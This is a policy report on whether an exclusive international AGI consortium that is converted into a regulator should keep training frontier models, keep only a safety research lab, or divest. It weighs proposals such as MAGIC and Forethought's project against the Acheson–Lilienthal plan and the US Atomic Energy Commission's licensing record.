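# Should a former exclusive AGI developer keep building frontier models once it becomes a regulator?

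## The consortium, the regulator and the three options

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do. A handful of companies lead the work towards it. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that governments move the most advanced part of this work from competing companies to one international body, which alone could develop AI above a set threshold. The main purpose of such an exclusive consortium is to end the race between developers, so that nobody cuts corners on safety for fear of coming second.

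The consortium's exclusive right might not last. Governments could decide that the danger is manageable, or that the monopoly is more dangerous than competition, and let other developers back in. Somebody would then have to license and inspect those developers, and the consortium would be an obvious candidate because it would have the expertise, the computers and a treaty behind it. This report calls the change from sole developer to regulator "conversion". After conversion, the consortium would still have a laboratory. It could keep training frontier models (models at or near the highest level of general capability reached at the time), confine itself to safety research, or leave development altogether. A regulator that builds frontier models may understand its licensees better, but it may also judge them less fairly, and they may trust it less.

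### MAGIC and its preferred designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes the purest form of the exclusive consortium. States that signed its treaty would forbid anyone but MAGIC to train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that make up a training run. This is strict, since GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, used about twenty times as much, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Cloud-computing companies would refuse jobs above the limit, and members would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The paper adopts no single definition of AGI, and in practice the threshold serves as one.

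MAGIC would operate in near-military secrecy, on computers cut off from outside networks. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, sign non-disclosure agreements enforced by the threat of prison, and agree not to work on similar projects after leaving. All member states would share the benefits, which would start with scientific discoveries and might later include income from systems that automate a large part of today's work.

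The MAGIC proposal says the consortium can "lay the groundwork for long-term, safe regulation of advanced AI", but it does not explain how. It names no date or condition for ending the exclusive right and gives the laboratory no later role. Miotti's *Taking control*, a set of recommendations to the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, comes closer to an explanation. In that version, MAGIC sets two limits. Only MAGIC may train above the higher one. Between the two, companies may train if they convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low. MAGIC would therefore build models and make rules for other builders from the start. It would also decide where its own monopoly begins, because it sets and revises the higher limit. Conversion would hardly need a new institution, since members would only have to abolish the higher limit and extend licensing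 to the frontier.

More important for a future regulator, MAGIC's mandate already favors some architectures over others. Architecture here means the basic design of an AI system and, more loosely, a developer's technical approach. Today's leading systems are very large neural networks whose inner workings even their makers cannot fully understand, and Hausenloy and colleagues want to restrict this "black-box" method. MAGIC would begin by experimenting with models at the GPT-4 level, try to make them more interpretable and more bounded, and move to greater capability only after proving each step safe. Hausenloy and colleagues speak approvingly of designs such as "Cognitive Emulation", which tries to make a system predictably limited by having it imitate human-like reasoning, and the Open Agency model, which keeps a system's picture of the world separate from its planning and acting. *A Narrow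 Path*, a 2024 plan that Miotti wrote with others, also calls for AI that is "safe by design".

In the MAGIC proposal, Hausenloy and his co-authors concede that they lack substantial empirical evidence for safer architectures, and that none of the designs they list can compete with black-box systems that get more computing power. Both concessions bear directly on conversion. If MAGIC follows its mandate for ten years and then becomes the regulator, its first applicants will probably bring large black-box models, because those are what commercial developers know how to build. The people reading the applications will have spent their careers on the premise that building such models is the wrong approach.

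They may be right. A regulator with no technical opinions would be useless, and ten years of experiments could confirm its founding hunch. But the mandate contained the preference before there was evidence for it, and because the experiments would be secret, an applicant could not easily tell whether the regulator's view rested on evidence or on the mandate. Self-preference, the tendency of a regulator to judge its own designs or similar ones more favourably than others, would be hard to prove or disprove here.

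### When the laboratory is a contractor

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a different kind of consortium in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note he presents as work in progress and expects to be wrong in many specifics. He defines AGI as AI that does essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the relevant people at any level of expertise. His model is Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Nine founding countries would lead the project, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the votes. This consortium, too, would license others from its first day. Members could train models above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, only with the project's approval and under checks that the models were not gaining a serious ability to automate AI research.

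Unlike MAGIC, the draft treaty is explicitly interim. It calls for definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives a reason for the time limit that has little to do with licensing. The first project to build AGI could turn into a de facto world government, and nobody should hand over that power permanently in advance. At the deadline, members could convert the project into a regulator, renew the monopoly or do something else, but the clause obliges them to consider the question.

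"Keeping the lab" is an odd phrase for this proposal, because the researchers, who have most of the skill, would work for one or more companies (MacAskill mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and not for the project. The project would pay these companies and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would own the resulting models and other intellectual property. Its data centres would be in the founding countries, with switches that let each founding government shut them down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

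A converted project that wanted to keep building models could renew the contract, but it would then be a customer of one licensee while judging that licensee's competitors. It could instead hire the contractor's team. If it wanted only to study and test models, it could keep the existing models and the computers and recruit its own scientists. If it wanted to stop developing models, it could let the contract lapse and transfer the intellectual property to a private company, a step the Forethought draft already lists among the major decisions requiring a two-thirds vote. The former contractor might then apply to the project for a licence for a model the project had paid for.

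Contracting out the work also weakens the usual argument for a regulator that builds, which is that it learns by building. The contractor's engineers do most of the learning, and the project's officials learn what the engineers pass on. Unless the contract provides for seconded staff, complete training records and honest accounts of failed runs, the project could fund frontier development for a decade and still become a regulator with much the same gaps in its knowledge as one that had never built anything.

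### Separating builder and regulator from the start

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) avoids converting a developer into a regulator by keeping the two roles separate from the start. It sorts AI systems by risk. Developers could build systems of manageable risk under licence, a joint international Laboratory would handle those of higher but tolerable risk, and nobody could build the most dangerous ones. A separate Agency would write the licensing standards, accredit national bodies to license and audit, do this work itself in countries without such a body, and recommend responses to breaches. The Laboratory could train systems above the licensing ceiling only if a political Council authorised it on the Agency's recommendation. A scientific Commission would assess risks, and an Adjudicator would settle disputes.

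This is structural separation, which puts regulation and development in different bodies, whereas internal separation keeps staff, data and budgets apart inside one body. Structural separation has an advantage if the danger recedes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe a future in which safety techniques improve quickly and few if any models need to stay in the joint Laboratory. The licensing tier then grows, the Agency carries on with work it already does, and nobody has to decide whether a regulator may keep its lab. The arrangement leaves open how the Agency and the Commission would understand systems that only the Laboratory had built.

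Belfield also separates the roles. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set standards and carry out inspections, while a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would train the frontier models. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) likewise describe a governance organisation, a body to develop or acquire frontier AI and a safety research project as separate institutional models, though they add that the functions could be grouped differently. For the developing body, they cite the Atomic Development Authority, an international agency proposed in 1946 to both own and oversee dangerous nuclear work.

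### The three options

Under the first option, a full frontier lab, the regulator keeps training its own frontier models. This would be expensive to sustain indefinitely. Belfield, extrapolating in 2024, expected that the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power and cumulative investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The regulator could ask governments for such sums every few years, or it could earn them by selling what it builds. Selling is easier to sustain, but it puts the regulator in the same market as its licensees.

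With a safety research lab, the regulator would study and test frontier models but not train them, though it might train small models for experiments. Its main work would be confirmatory research, which means checking a licensee's safety claims itself instead of relying on the licensee's results. Ho and colleagues warn that an international safety project could struggle to get adequate access to companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the labs where they are most useful. A regulator can solve much of the access problem by making access a condition of the licence, but it would still compete with the labs for researchers.

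Divestment means that the regulator sells, transfers or closes its development work and keeps only oversight. A sale creates a licensee with a head start, staffed by the regulator's former colleagues. A transfer to another public body produces something like the arrangement of Cass-Beggs and colleagues, but later. Closure leaves no awkward successor but scatters the people who know how the models work, and under MAGIC's terms those people could not join another developer. A regulator that has divested can still employ experts and pay outsiders to run tests.

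### What a regulator has to know

Any of these regulators would write standards, license developers, audit them and enforce the rules. At each step it would face an information gap, which is everything a licensee knows about its own system that the regulator does not. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the technical teams working directly with the models will be the first to know of a new danger, possibly before training has finished, and that new capabilities can surprise even them.

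Part of the gap concerns the particular system, such as what data went into it, which tests it failed and what the engineers argued about. The regulator learns these things by demanding records, interviewing staff and testing the model; building its own model would not reveal them. The other part is general know-how, such as what a normal training run looks like, which faults are common, how easily a model can pass a test for the wrong reasons, and how burdensome a given precaution is in practice. Building models might help with this part, though how much depends on the task.

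To write standards, a regulator must know which hazards arise, which precautions work and where to set thresholds. Thresholds need constant revision because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge. A regulator with a frontier lab could measure that improvement in its own training runs, while one without a lab must infer it from what developers publish or disclose. Running a lab might also help the regulator find new hazards early. Ho and colleagues argue that a body holding cutting-edge AI could give experts a head start in studying threats that other systems are likely to pose.

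Licensing requires a judgement about one proposal. In Belfield's scheme, a developer would first make a structured case that a planned training run was acceptably safe, covering the capabilities it expected, its security and its plans for tests. It might later need a second approval before release. Miotti puts the burden of proof on the developer, but admits that experts do not yet know how to show that an advanced system is safe. As long as that holds, the regulator cannot check results against an agreed standard of proof and has to rely on experienced judgement. Experience of building models would therefore matter most in licensing, as would any prejudice acquired with it.

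An auditor needs access to data centres, records and the model, perhaps including its weights, to establish what the developer did. Belfield describes methods that don't require a frontier lab, such as sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips to detect whether someone is using them for an undeclared training run. People who have run large training jobs would probably notice a suspicious log sooner, but a regulator can hire them.

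Enforcement depends mostly on legal powers and on the cooperation of chip and cloud companies. The regulator must know when a breach has occurred and how serious it is, and must also know how fast it can stop a training run. Miotti proposes regular drills for this. Building frontier models adds little to enforcement, and a regulator with a full frontier lab may also one day have to shut down its own project.

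The regulator might therefore need to build models only to maintain the tacit skill of people who have recently trained a frontier model, and to have an independent way to check licensees' claims about what is possible and what it costs. Recruitment supplies some of this knowledge for a while, but the skill soon goes out of date. Building supplies it only to the extent that the regulator's models resemble those of its licensees. A converted MAGIC that kept to bounded designs would gain limited insight into black-box systems. If it switched to black-box training to keep up, it would be doing what its founders set it up to restrict.

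A regulator could also leave most of the technical knowledge with developers. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that the gap in knowledge between regulators and frontier developers favours making developers responsible for finding adequate safety practices, while regulators draw on their expertise and information. This requires a collaborative relationship, but *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a study of the government bodies that now test AI models, reports concern that closeness to leading companies may distort oversight. A regulator without a lab has no models of its own to become attached to, but it may come to depend on the companies it licenses.

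### Promotion, attachment and competition

A regulator that builds frontier models has at least three conflicts of interest, which push its decisions in different directions, though critics often speak of only one.

A regulator with a duty to promote the technology is inclined to approve everyone's requests, and it can have that duty without running a laboratory. Belfield would give his inspecting agency a dual mandate like the IAEA's, to spread the benefits of frontier AI and guard against its dangers, even though others would build it. The world AI organisation outlined on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law site, would similarly monitor compliance with safety standards and help to transfer technology. Such a duty may be worth having, since many countries would see little reason to join a regime that offered them only restrictions. But closing a regulator's lab would not remove the duty,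 which only a change in its mandate could do.

Attachment to its own design makes a regulator favour applicants whose systems resemble its own. MAGIC's scientists could have no financial stake and still find bounded architectures more convincing than they should. Divestment would weaken this bias slowly, as people left and memories faded. Running a safety research lab might only shift the bias, because a regulator that had invented a test or a safety technique could come to favour licensees who used it.

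A regulator that competes commercially has a reason to refuse or delay its rivals' models, whatever their design. This risk would remain under MacAskill's proposal if its rules survived the conversion, because member countries receive profits in proportion to their investment and also vote, by equity, on enforcement. Governments would then be voting on penalties for companies that competed with their own asset. Developers would also have good reason to tell such a regulator as little as the law allows, for fear that their secrets would reach its lab, so a lab meant to narrow the information gap could widen it. Internal separation is meant to address this fear, but it works only if licensees believe in it. Selling the lab removes the competitive motive, provided the regulator keeps no shares or royalties.

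If an applicant has closely copied the regulator's architecture, attachment would make the regulator lenient, while competition would make it hostile, since a close copy is likely to take the regulator's customers. A duty to promote would favour this applicant as it would any other. A regulator's record of decisions may therefore show which conflict influenced them, and a remedy for one conflict can leave the others unchanged.

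No AGI consortium exists to study, but some bodies in nuclear power, vaccines, interbank payments and satellite communications have been both builder and overseer, or have given up one of those roles. The first question about each is what it learned by building that it could not have learned by inspection, hiring or research. The best evidence would be a hazard it caught, or a false claim it saw through, because its own staff had done the work. The second question is how building distorted its oversight, including which applicants it favoured, which dangers it played down and what licensees kept from it. The third question, for bodies that stopped building, is whether their judgement got worse, how long that took and whether anyone trusted them more.

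## The Atomic Development Authority of 1946: the argument for a regulator that builds

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control the technology, and the American government needed a plan to bring to it. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson gave the job to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the chairman, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public development and power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The other three were executives at New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. They worked almost full-time for seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, set out their plan for the Atomic Development Authority. All five had run or helped to run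 organisations that built things, which may have influenced their view of what a regulator needs.

The consultants divided atomic work according to whether it could bring a country closer to a bomb. They classed three activities as dangerous and reserved them for the Authority: mining uranium and thorium, enriching uranium or making plutonium, and researching atomic explosives. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of ore and run the refineries and production plants. Nations and their companies could do the rest under licence, including running small research reactors and, later, power stations. The power stations would use "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have contaminated to make it hard to use in a bomb. Licensees would lease this fuel, and the lease would give the Authority's staff a right to enter their sites.

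The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection, but gave up on it as the main safeguard. Peaceful and military programmes follow the same path for much of the way, so an inspector would have to judge what a government intended. A single diffusion plant for enriching uranium might need 300 inspectors, checking people as well as instruments. Governments would resent the intrusion and still suspect each other. The consultants thought inspection could work only if something else first reduced how much of it was needed.

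### Knowing where the danger begins

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that the regulator had to be at least as inventive as anyone who might try to evade it. The field was changing quickly, and new methods would open new routes to a bomb that the regulator would have to recognise early. A body that only policed would soon fall behind, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. An operator who planned to cheat would also hide the discoveries that made cheating possible. The report applies this reasoning even to atomic explosives, which it says the Authority should study itself. Only the "best informed agency" could tell where dangerous work began, and if a new material turned out to be usable in weapons, the Authority should be the first to know.

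This argument doesn't depend on a monopoly. Conversion increases the regulator's need for knowledge, because it then has several licensees to keep up with. But a monopoly would have made that knowledge easier to get. The Authority would have led in explosives because the law would have forbidden anyone else to work on them. A converted AI consortium would have to keep up with rich and capable licensees without such a ban, and could fail.

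Because of its monopoly, the Authority would also have had nobody else's explosives to study, so it would have had to do the work itself to understand a new one. A regulator of AI developers, by contrast, can demand access to the models they train. The consultants did claim that staff needed to design and operate reactors to stay competent, but they were arguing against a pure police force. They never compared the Authority with a strong research body that ran no plants, which is roughly what a safety research lab would be. Their argument shows that a regulator needs to do its own original research, but not that it must train frontier models.

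The consultants' own forecasts give some idea of how far a builder's knowledge protects against error. They had unlimited access to the people and plants that had produced the bomb, and they made three technical judgements on which the plan leaned:

- They expected denaturing to make a large class of power reactors safe to license. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, found that nobody had demonstrated it in the following 25 years, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, state flatly that it is not technically possible.
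- They thought rich uranium ore occurred only in special geological conditions, so that one agency could control it. Prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it.
- They wrote that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, could not be maintained on earth for the foreseeable future. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, in November 1952.

The consultants left facts out for security reasons, so the published text may understate what they knew, and they warned that new methods might defeat denaturing. The fusion example also helps their case, since continued weapons research showed what was possible. Still, they had access to the best builders in the world and based half their scheme on denaturing, which did not work. The first prominent doubt about it in the negotiations came from Bernard Baruch, a financier with little technical background.

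### Recruits and colleagues

The consultants also argued that an agency that developed atomic energy would recruit better people than one that only policed it. They feared that the dreary work of auditing accounts and looking for bad faith would attract the sort of man who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition. Development work would let the agency offer recruits a place in a growing field, as the airlines did.

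This also holds after conversion, but the regulator would have to compete for staff. Under the 1946 proposal, a scientist who wanted to do the dangerous work would have had one lawful employer. After conversion there would be several, most of them probably paying more than an international body. The regulator would need to offer interesting work, but that work need not be training frontier models. Some researchers might prefer taking apart every developer's best models to helping build one of them.

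The later history of nuclear inspection counts against the strong form of the argument. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects without producing fuel or weapons. Wu describes its inspectors as professionals in the control of nuclear materials, in contrast to the researcher-inspectors of the 1946 plan. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article in a Los Alamos journal, reports that every IAEA inspector must train at Los Alamos on measuring instruments, many of which the laboratory developed. So an inspectorate can draw on the skill of a separate builder, but it then depends on a laboratory that belongs to one of its member states. The IAEA's task is also narrower than an AI regulator's, because its inspectors know what they are looking for, even though plutonium is difficult to measure.

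The consultants also expected researchers who came as colleagues to notice things that inspectors would miss. The Authority would send scientists to licensed laboratories to both do research and inspect. Its engineers would often visit licensed power reactors, mainly to advise the operators, and would learn what was going on there in the process. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicts that this would work far better than any direct inspection.

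It might have, if the visitors knew more than their hosts and the hosts wanted their help. With AI, once the developer has become a regulator, it is doubtful that any regulator would know more, because a licensee at the frontier will usually understand its own system best. It is also doubtful that licensees would want help from a regulator with a full frontier lab, because its visitors would go home to a competing project. The consultants had complained that under pure inspection, foreigners would pry into industrial secrets, and foreigners who could use those secrets would be even less welcome.

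A safety research lab fits the colleague argument better. Its staff could offer tests and techniques that a licensee wanted, and they would have no rival model to improve. They might still become too friendly with the licensee. The consultants valued close association for the information it would bring, but did not discuss whether an engineer who had advised on a design would be slow to condemn it.

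### Plants that are easy to audit

An agency that develops a technology can choose the version that is easiest to check. The Authority might leave a uranium deposit in the ground because its output would be hard to audit, or prefer one way of enriching uranium because it was easier to control. The consultants thought it very important for the same staff to plan for development and control together.

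Conversion removes most of this advantage, since licensees design their own systems. The consortium would keep what it had learned during its exclusive years. In that time it could work out which records of a training run an auditor needs, how to log every access to a model's weights, and how to lay out a data centre so that an outsider can tell what the chips are doing. It could then make these practices licence conditions. It would have this knowledge at conversion whether or not the lab stayed open, although the knowledge would need updating as methods changed.

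The consultants also planned to impose design rules on licensees. A licensed power reactor was to have no place where an operator could insert uranium to breed new bomb material, and its iron or lead structure might have to be impossible to remove. Writing such a rule takes engineering knowledge, and the rule can hide a regulator's preference for its own designs. Ease of audit is a good reason to favour an architecture, but people find the systems they built the easiest to audit. A rule that states what an auditor must be able to establish, and leaves the design to the applicant, would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the regulator would still decide whether the auditor had established enough.

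### The signal that conversion switches off

The advantage of the Authority that the consultants stressed most was that banned activity is far easier to notice than a fault in permitted activity. Under their plan, anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, whatever the mine was for, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls the opening of such a mine a "red light" in itself. The same went for a plutonium reactor. A converted regulator would largely lose this advantage.

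Once other developers hold licences, a large training run is no longer proof of a violation. The regulator has to find out whether a licensed run is breaking its conditions, which is the kind of question the consultants thought inspectors could not answer reliably. If licences name the developer and the site, a run by an unlicensed developer or at an unregistered site is still illegal, whatever its purpose. Inside licensed data centres, the regulator needs records, tests and judgement to detect violations.

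The Authority can be cited in favour of keeping the lab, but its designers would have accepted converting an exclusive developer into a regulator only if new knowledge had made the developer's work safe. They saw no hope of safety if nations or their citizens carried on intrinsically dangerous work, however good the inspectors were. Their plan allowed for conversion because they expected the line between safe and dangerous work to shift in both directions. Conversion should therefore follow evidence that frontier development has become safer, and a regulator's skill in building is no substitute for that evidence.

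### Keeping the dangerous tier and licensing the rest

The Authority would hold a monopoly over one tier of activity and license the other. The consultants rejected a monopoly over everything because it "would be hard to live under" and might lose the scheme support. They also wanted outside laboratories to keep the Authority's experts in touch with other people's ideas and to limit bureaucratic inbreeding.

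The two tiers depended on each other. Safe reactors would burn material that only dangerous plants could make, and those plants would also generate power. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from the safe tier would require about one kilowatt from the dangerous tier. If atomic power grew large, the international monopoly would therefore own roughly half of it, with the rest open to competition.

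This suggests a fourth option for an AI consortium, which is to keep its exclusive right only for training above a new, higher threshold and license everything below it. Miotti's two-limit version of MAGIC would work this way from the start. The regulator would not be judging rivals to its most advanced models, since nobody else could lawfully make models that advanced. The red light would still work in the upper tier. The regulator's lab would also have a legally protected head start on its licensees in finding new dangers, which is probably the best reason to build for a regulator that wants to write rules in advance.

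The first difficulty would be deciding which activities are too dangerous to license. In 1946 that distinction depended on scarce ore and denatured fuel, and neither proved a reliable basis for it. A limit on computation would also become unreliable as algorithms improve. The consultants also asked how the Authority could take back a licensed activity that proved dangerous. Their partial answer was that reactors need fresh fuel, which the Authority would own. A company that already has a trained model needs only computers to run it, so the AI regulator would need power over those computers.

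The regulator would also have an interest in where the line fell, because a higher threshold would shrink its monopoly. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* leaves open which changes would need the approval of governments, which could go to a UN body such as the Security Council, and which the Authority could make alone. Wu recounts that the UN negotiators later went further on a related point. Their second report treated the agency's ownership as a trust held for the member states, and had the treaty fix the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles because such decisions affected world security. An AI consortium with a reserved tier should not set its own boundary either, though it could supply the evidence for another body to decide.

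A reserved tier might sacrifice more benefits in AI than in atomic energy. The consultants could leave some of the most promising atomic uses, such as tracers for medicine and research, in national and private hands, whereas the most capable AI models may well be the most valuable. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development, the technology is already used across the economy, and entry is easier than it was in the nuclear field. Pressure to open the reserved tier would therefore be strong. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a commentary that applies the history to AI, tentatively concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. This conclusion favours keeping the reserved tier small.

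With those conditions, the mixed arrangement looks workable for a period when governments trust some frontier development but not all of it. It is less convincing as a permanent settlement, and it postpones the decision about the lab until somebody proposes to open the last tier. It would also work better if the regulator did not build models in the licensed tier. The consultants, however, thought it unwise to keep the Authority out of safe activities, so it could have worked alongside the laboratories it licensed.

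### The worry about concentration

The consultants worried about giving one body too much to do, so they wanted the charter to concentrate only the functions that security required. They also proposed trying to keep radioactive isotope production in national hands so that the Authority would not grow too large. A UN organ would oversee the Authority, much as congressional committees watch the budgets and conduct of American agencies.

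These precautions deal with the Authority's size and accountability but hardly touch its impartiality as a judge. The Authority would both promote atomic energy and guard against its misuse, and the consultants treated the two purposes as complementary. They came closest to discussing a conflict of interest when they listed, among the hard problems, how licensed power stations would relate to the Authority's own power production, including who should get stations first. They suggested competitive bids and pricing rules in the charter. They did not ask whether engineers who had designed the Authority's reactors would judge anyone else's fairly. They had little reason to in 1946, because there was no private reactor industry.

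### Baruch's changes and the failure at the UN

President Truman chose Baruch to present the American position, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the argument from knowledge and, if anything, strengthened it. The Authority would lead the world in atomic knowledge and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

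Baruch also weakened the Authority as an owner. His adviser on mining doubted that one agency could manage all the world's ore, mining executives lobbied against international ownership, and another member of his team objected on behalf of private enterprise. In the speech, he therefore spoke of "dominion" over raw materials, which left room for national or private mines under the Authority's control. This was conversion on a small scale, because once others could mine lawfully, an open mine no longer proved wrongdoing, and the scheme needed the licences, accounts and inspectors that the consultants had hoped to avoid. Wu also notes that Baruch paid less attention than the consultants had to the link between developing the technology and inspecting it.

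The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing to ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months. He defended the veto, and later called international ownership and management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because the agency would interfere in the internal life of states. In December 1946 the UN commission approved the American approach with ten votes. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The commission reported a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test.

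Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes would each have been enough to prevent the agreement. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and many American officials did not want to give theirs up. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet weaknesses, and Baruch's plan required Moscow to reveal its uranium before the Americans gave up anything comparable. The Soviet cables introduced in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think agreement was possible or even desirable.

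Little of this bears on whether a regulator should build. Gromyko's complaint about ownership is the most relevant part, because it shows that an agency with plants on a country's soil can frighten that country more than one with only a right to visit. Otherwise the talks collapsed over bombs, vetoes and inspectors, before anyone could learn whether the Authority's scientists would have spotted a new danger or favoured their own reactors. The arguments for the Authority are therefore still untested predictions. The IAEA, which eventually took over part of the Authority's intended work, never received the mines or the production plants. The United States did combine regulating and building at home, in the Atomic Energy Commission that Congress created in August 1946.

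## The US Atomic Energy Commission: licensing others while still building

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) much of the power within the United States that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had wanted for their international Authority. Buck's *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1983) traces the decision to put development, production and control in one agency to the American plan for the United Nations. Lilienthal became the AEC's first chairman. The government owned every reactor and all the fissionable material, the fuel for both bombs and reactors. It also controlled the technical information. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors had to pass a security investigation. Private companies could not own reactors, so the AEC had no rival developers to regulate.

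The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended this near-monopoly. Companies could now own reactors, under license from the AEC, but not yet the fuel. No other case comes as close to converting a developer into a regulator, but the AEC gave up very little. It went on making weapons and developing reactors, and Congress gave it the added duty of encouraging private nuclear power. Like MacAskill's proposed project, it did most of its building through contractors. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), the AEC had about 6,700 employees in 1952, while its contractors had about 135,000.

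*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) attributes Congress's hurry to open the field mostly to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power, and to a wish to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses. Congress was not responding to evidence that reactors were safe. Walker had full access to the records and wrote without interference, but he was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited the AEC's regulatory work and so descended from one side of the disputes he describes.

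### A regulator that needed applicants

In January 1955 the AEC offered companies research in its own laboratories, subsidies for more research and seven years' free use of nuclear fuel. In return, the companies would pay to build reactors. Few were keen, since profits looked distant and an accident could ruin a company. Meanwhile the Democratic majority on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw the AEC, wanted the government to move faster. In 1956 two committee members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, introduced a bill ordering the AEC to build six pilot plants itself. Congress narrowly defeated it.

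Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, opposed the bill because he believed private industry would do the job better. The AEC needed private reactors soon to prove him right. Commissioner Willard Libby thought the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology at birth.

Such worries could easily influence a decision under the licensing system. Reactor technology was too new for general standards, so the AEC judged each application separately. Its regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed the plans, and then the commissioners decided. A company first needed a construction permit, which required "reasonable assurance" of safety, and later a licence to operate. It could therefore start building with safety questions still open, as long as the AEC believed they would be answered in time.

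### The Detroit breeder

In January 1956 a consortium led by the utility Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder turns a common form of uranium into plutonium and can produce more fuel than it uses. Engineers knew much less about breeders than about light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and which most American utilities later bought. The Detroit reactor would be cooled by liquid sodium, which carries heat well but can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The application was the first the AEC received under its new programme of incentives.

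The advisory committee found too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It doubted that the company could settle the open questions on its proposed schedule, and urged the AEC to expand its own experiments with breeders. The regulatory staff was more hopeful, because the company had agreed to run tests. On 2 August 1956 the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional" to mark the unanswered questions. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

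Strauss had already told a congressional hearing in June that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August. The day after Strauss testified, Thomas Murray, who later dissented, disclosed the advisers' conclusions at the same hearing. The AEC then offered the advisers' report to the Joint Committee only if it stayed confidential, and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

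The majority could reasonably point out that a construction permit did not allow the company to run the reactor, and that the company was risking its own money. But it is harder to refuse a licence for a finished reactor than for a planned one, especially for an agency whose programme depends on it. Three labour unions challenged the permit in court. The Supreme Court upheld the AEC in 1961, but its ruling that the permit was lawful did not settle whether granting it was wise.

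The plant received its operating licence in December 1965. On 5 October 1966, as its operators slowly raised the power, two of its 103 fuel assemblies partly melted because loose pieces of zirconium had blocked the flow of sodium. The company had installed the pieces to limit the damage from an accident but had left them off its construction drawings. No sodium leaked, and the extra radiation stayed local. The accident embarrassed the company, but it doesn't clearly show that the advisers of 1956 were right. A careful inspection might have revealed a part missing from the plant's drawings, but more experiments with breeders in general might not have.

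The Detroit case also counts against the simplest version of the argument for a regulator that builds. The AEC had produced electricity from an experimental breeder in Idaho in 1951, so few organisations can have known more about the technology. Yet the strongest doubts came from part-time advisers. Walker writes that the AEC was confident it could solve such problems because of the safety record of its own test reactors. Building reactors seems to have made the commissioners more willing to take the missing evidence on trust.

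Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, asked his staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had said much the same ten years earlier. In 1957 Congress instead established the advisory committee in law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked the changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to an accident insurance bill it badly wanted. The reforms made it harder to hide an inconvenient safety finding but didn't change the commissioners' reasons for overruling one.

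### How cooling became the last defence

American utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Manufacturers scaled up the designs they knew to as much as 1,000 megawatts of electricity, although nobody had experience operating plants much above 200.

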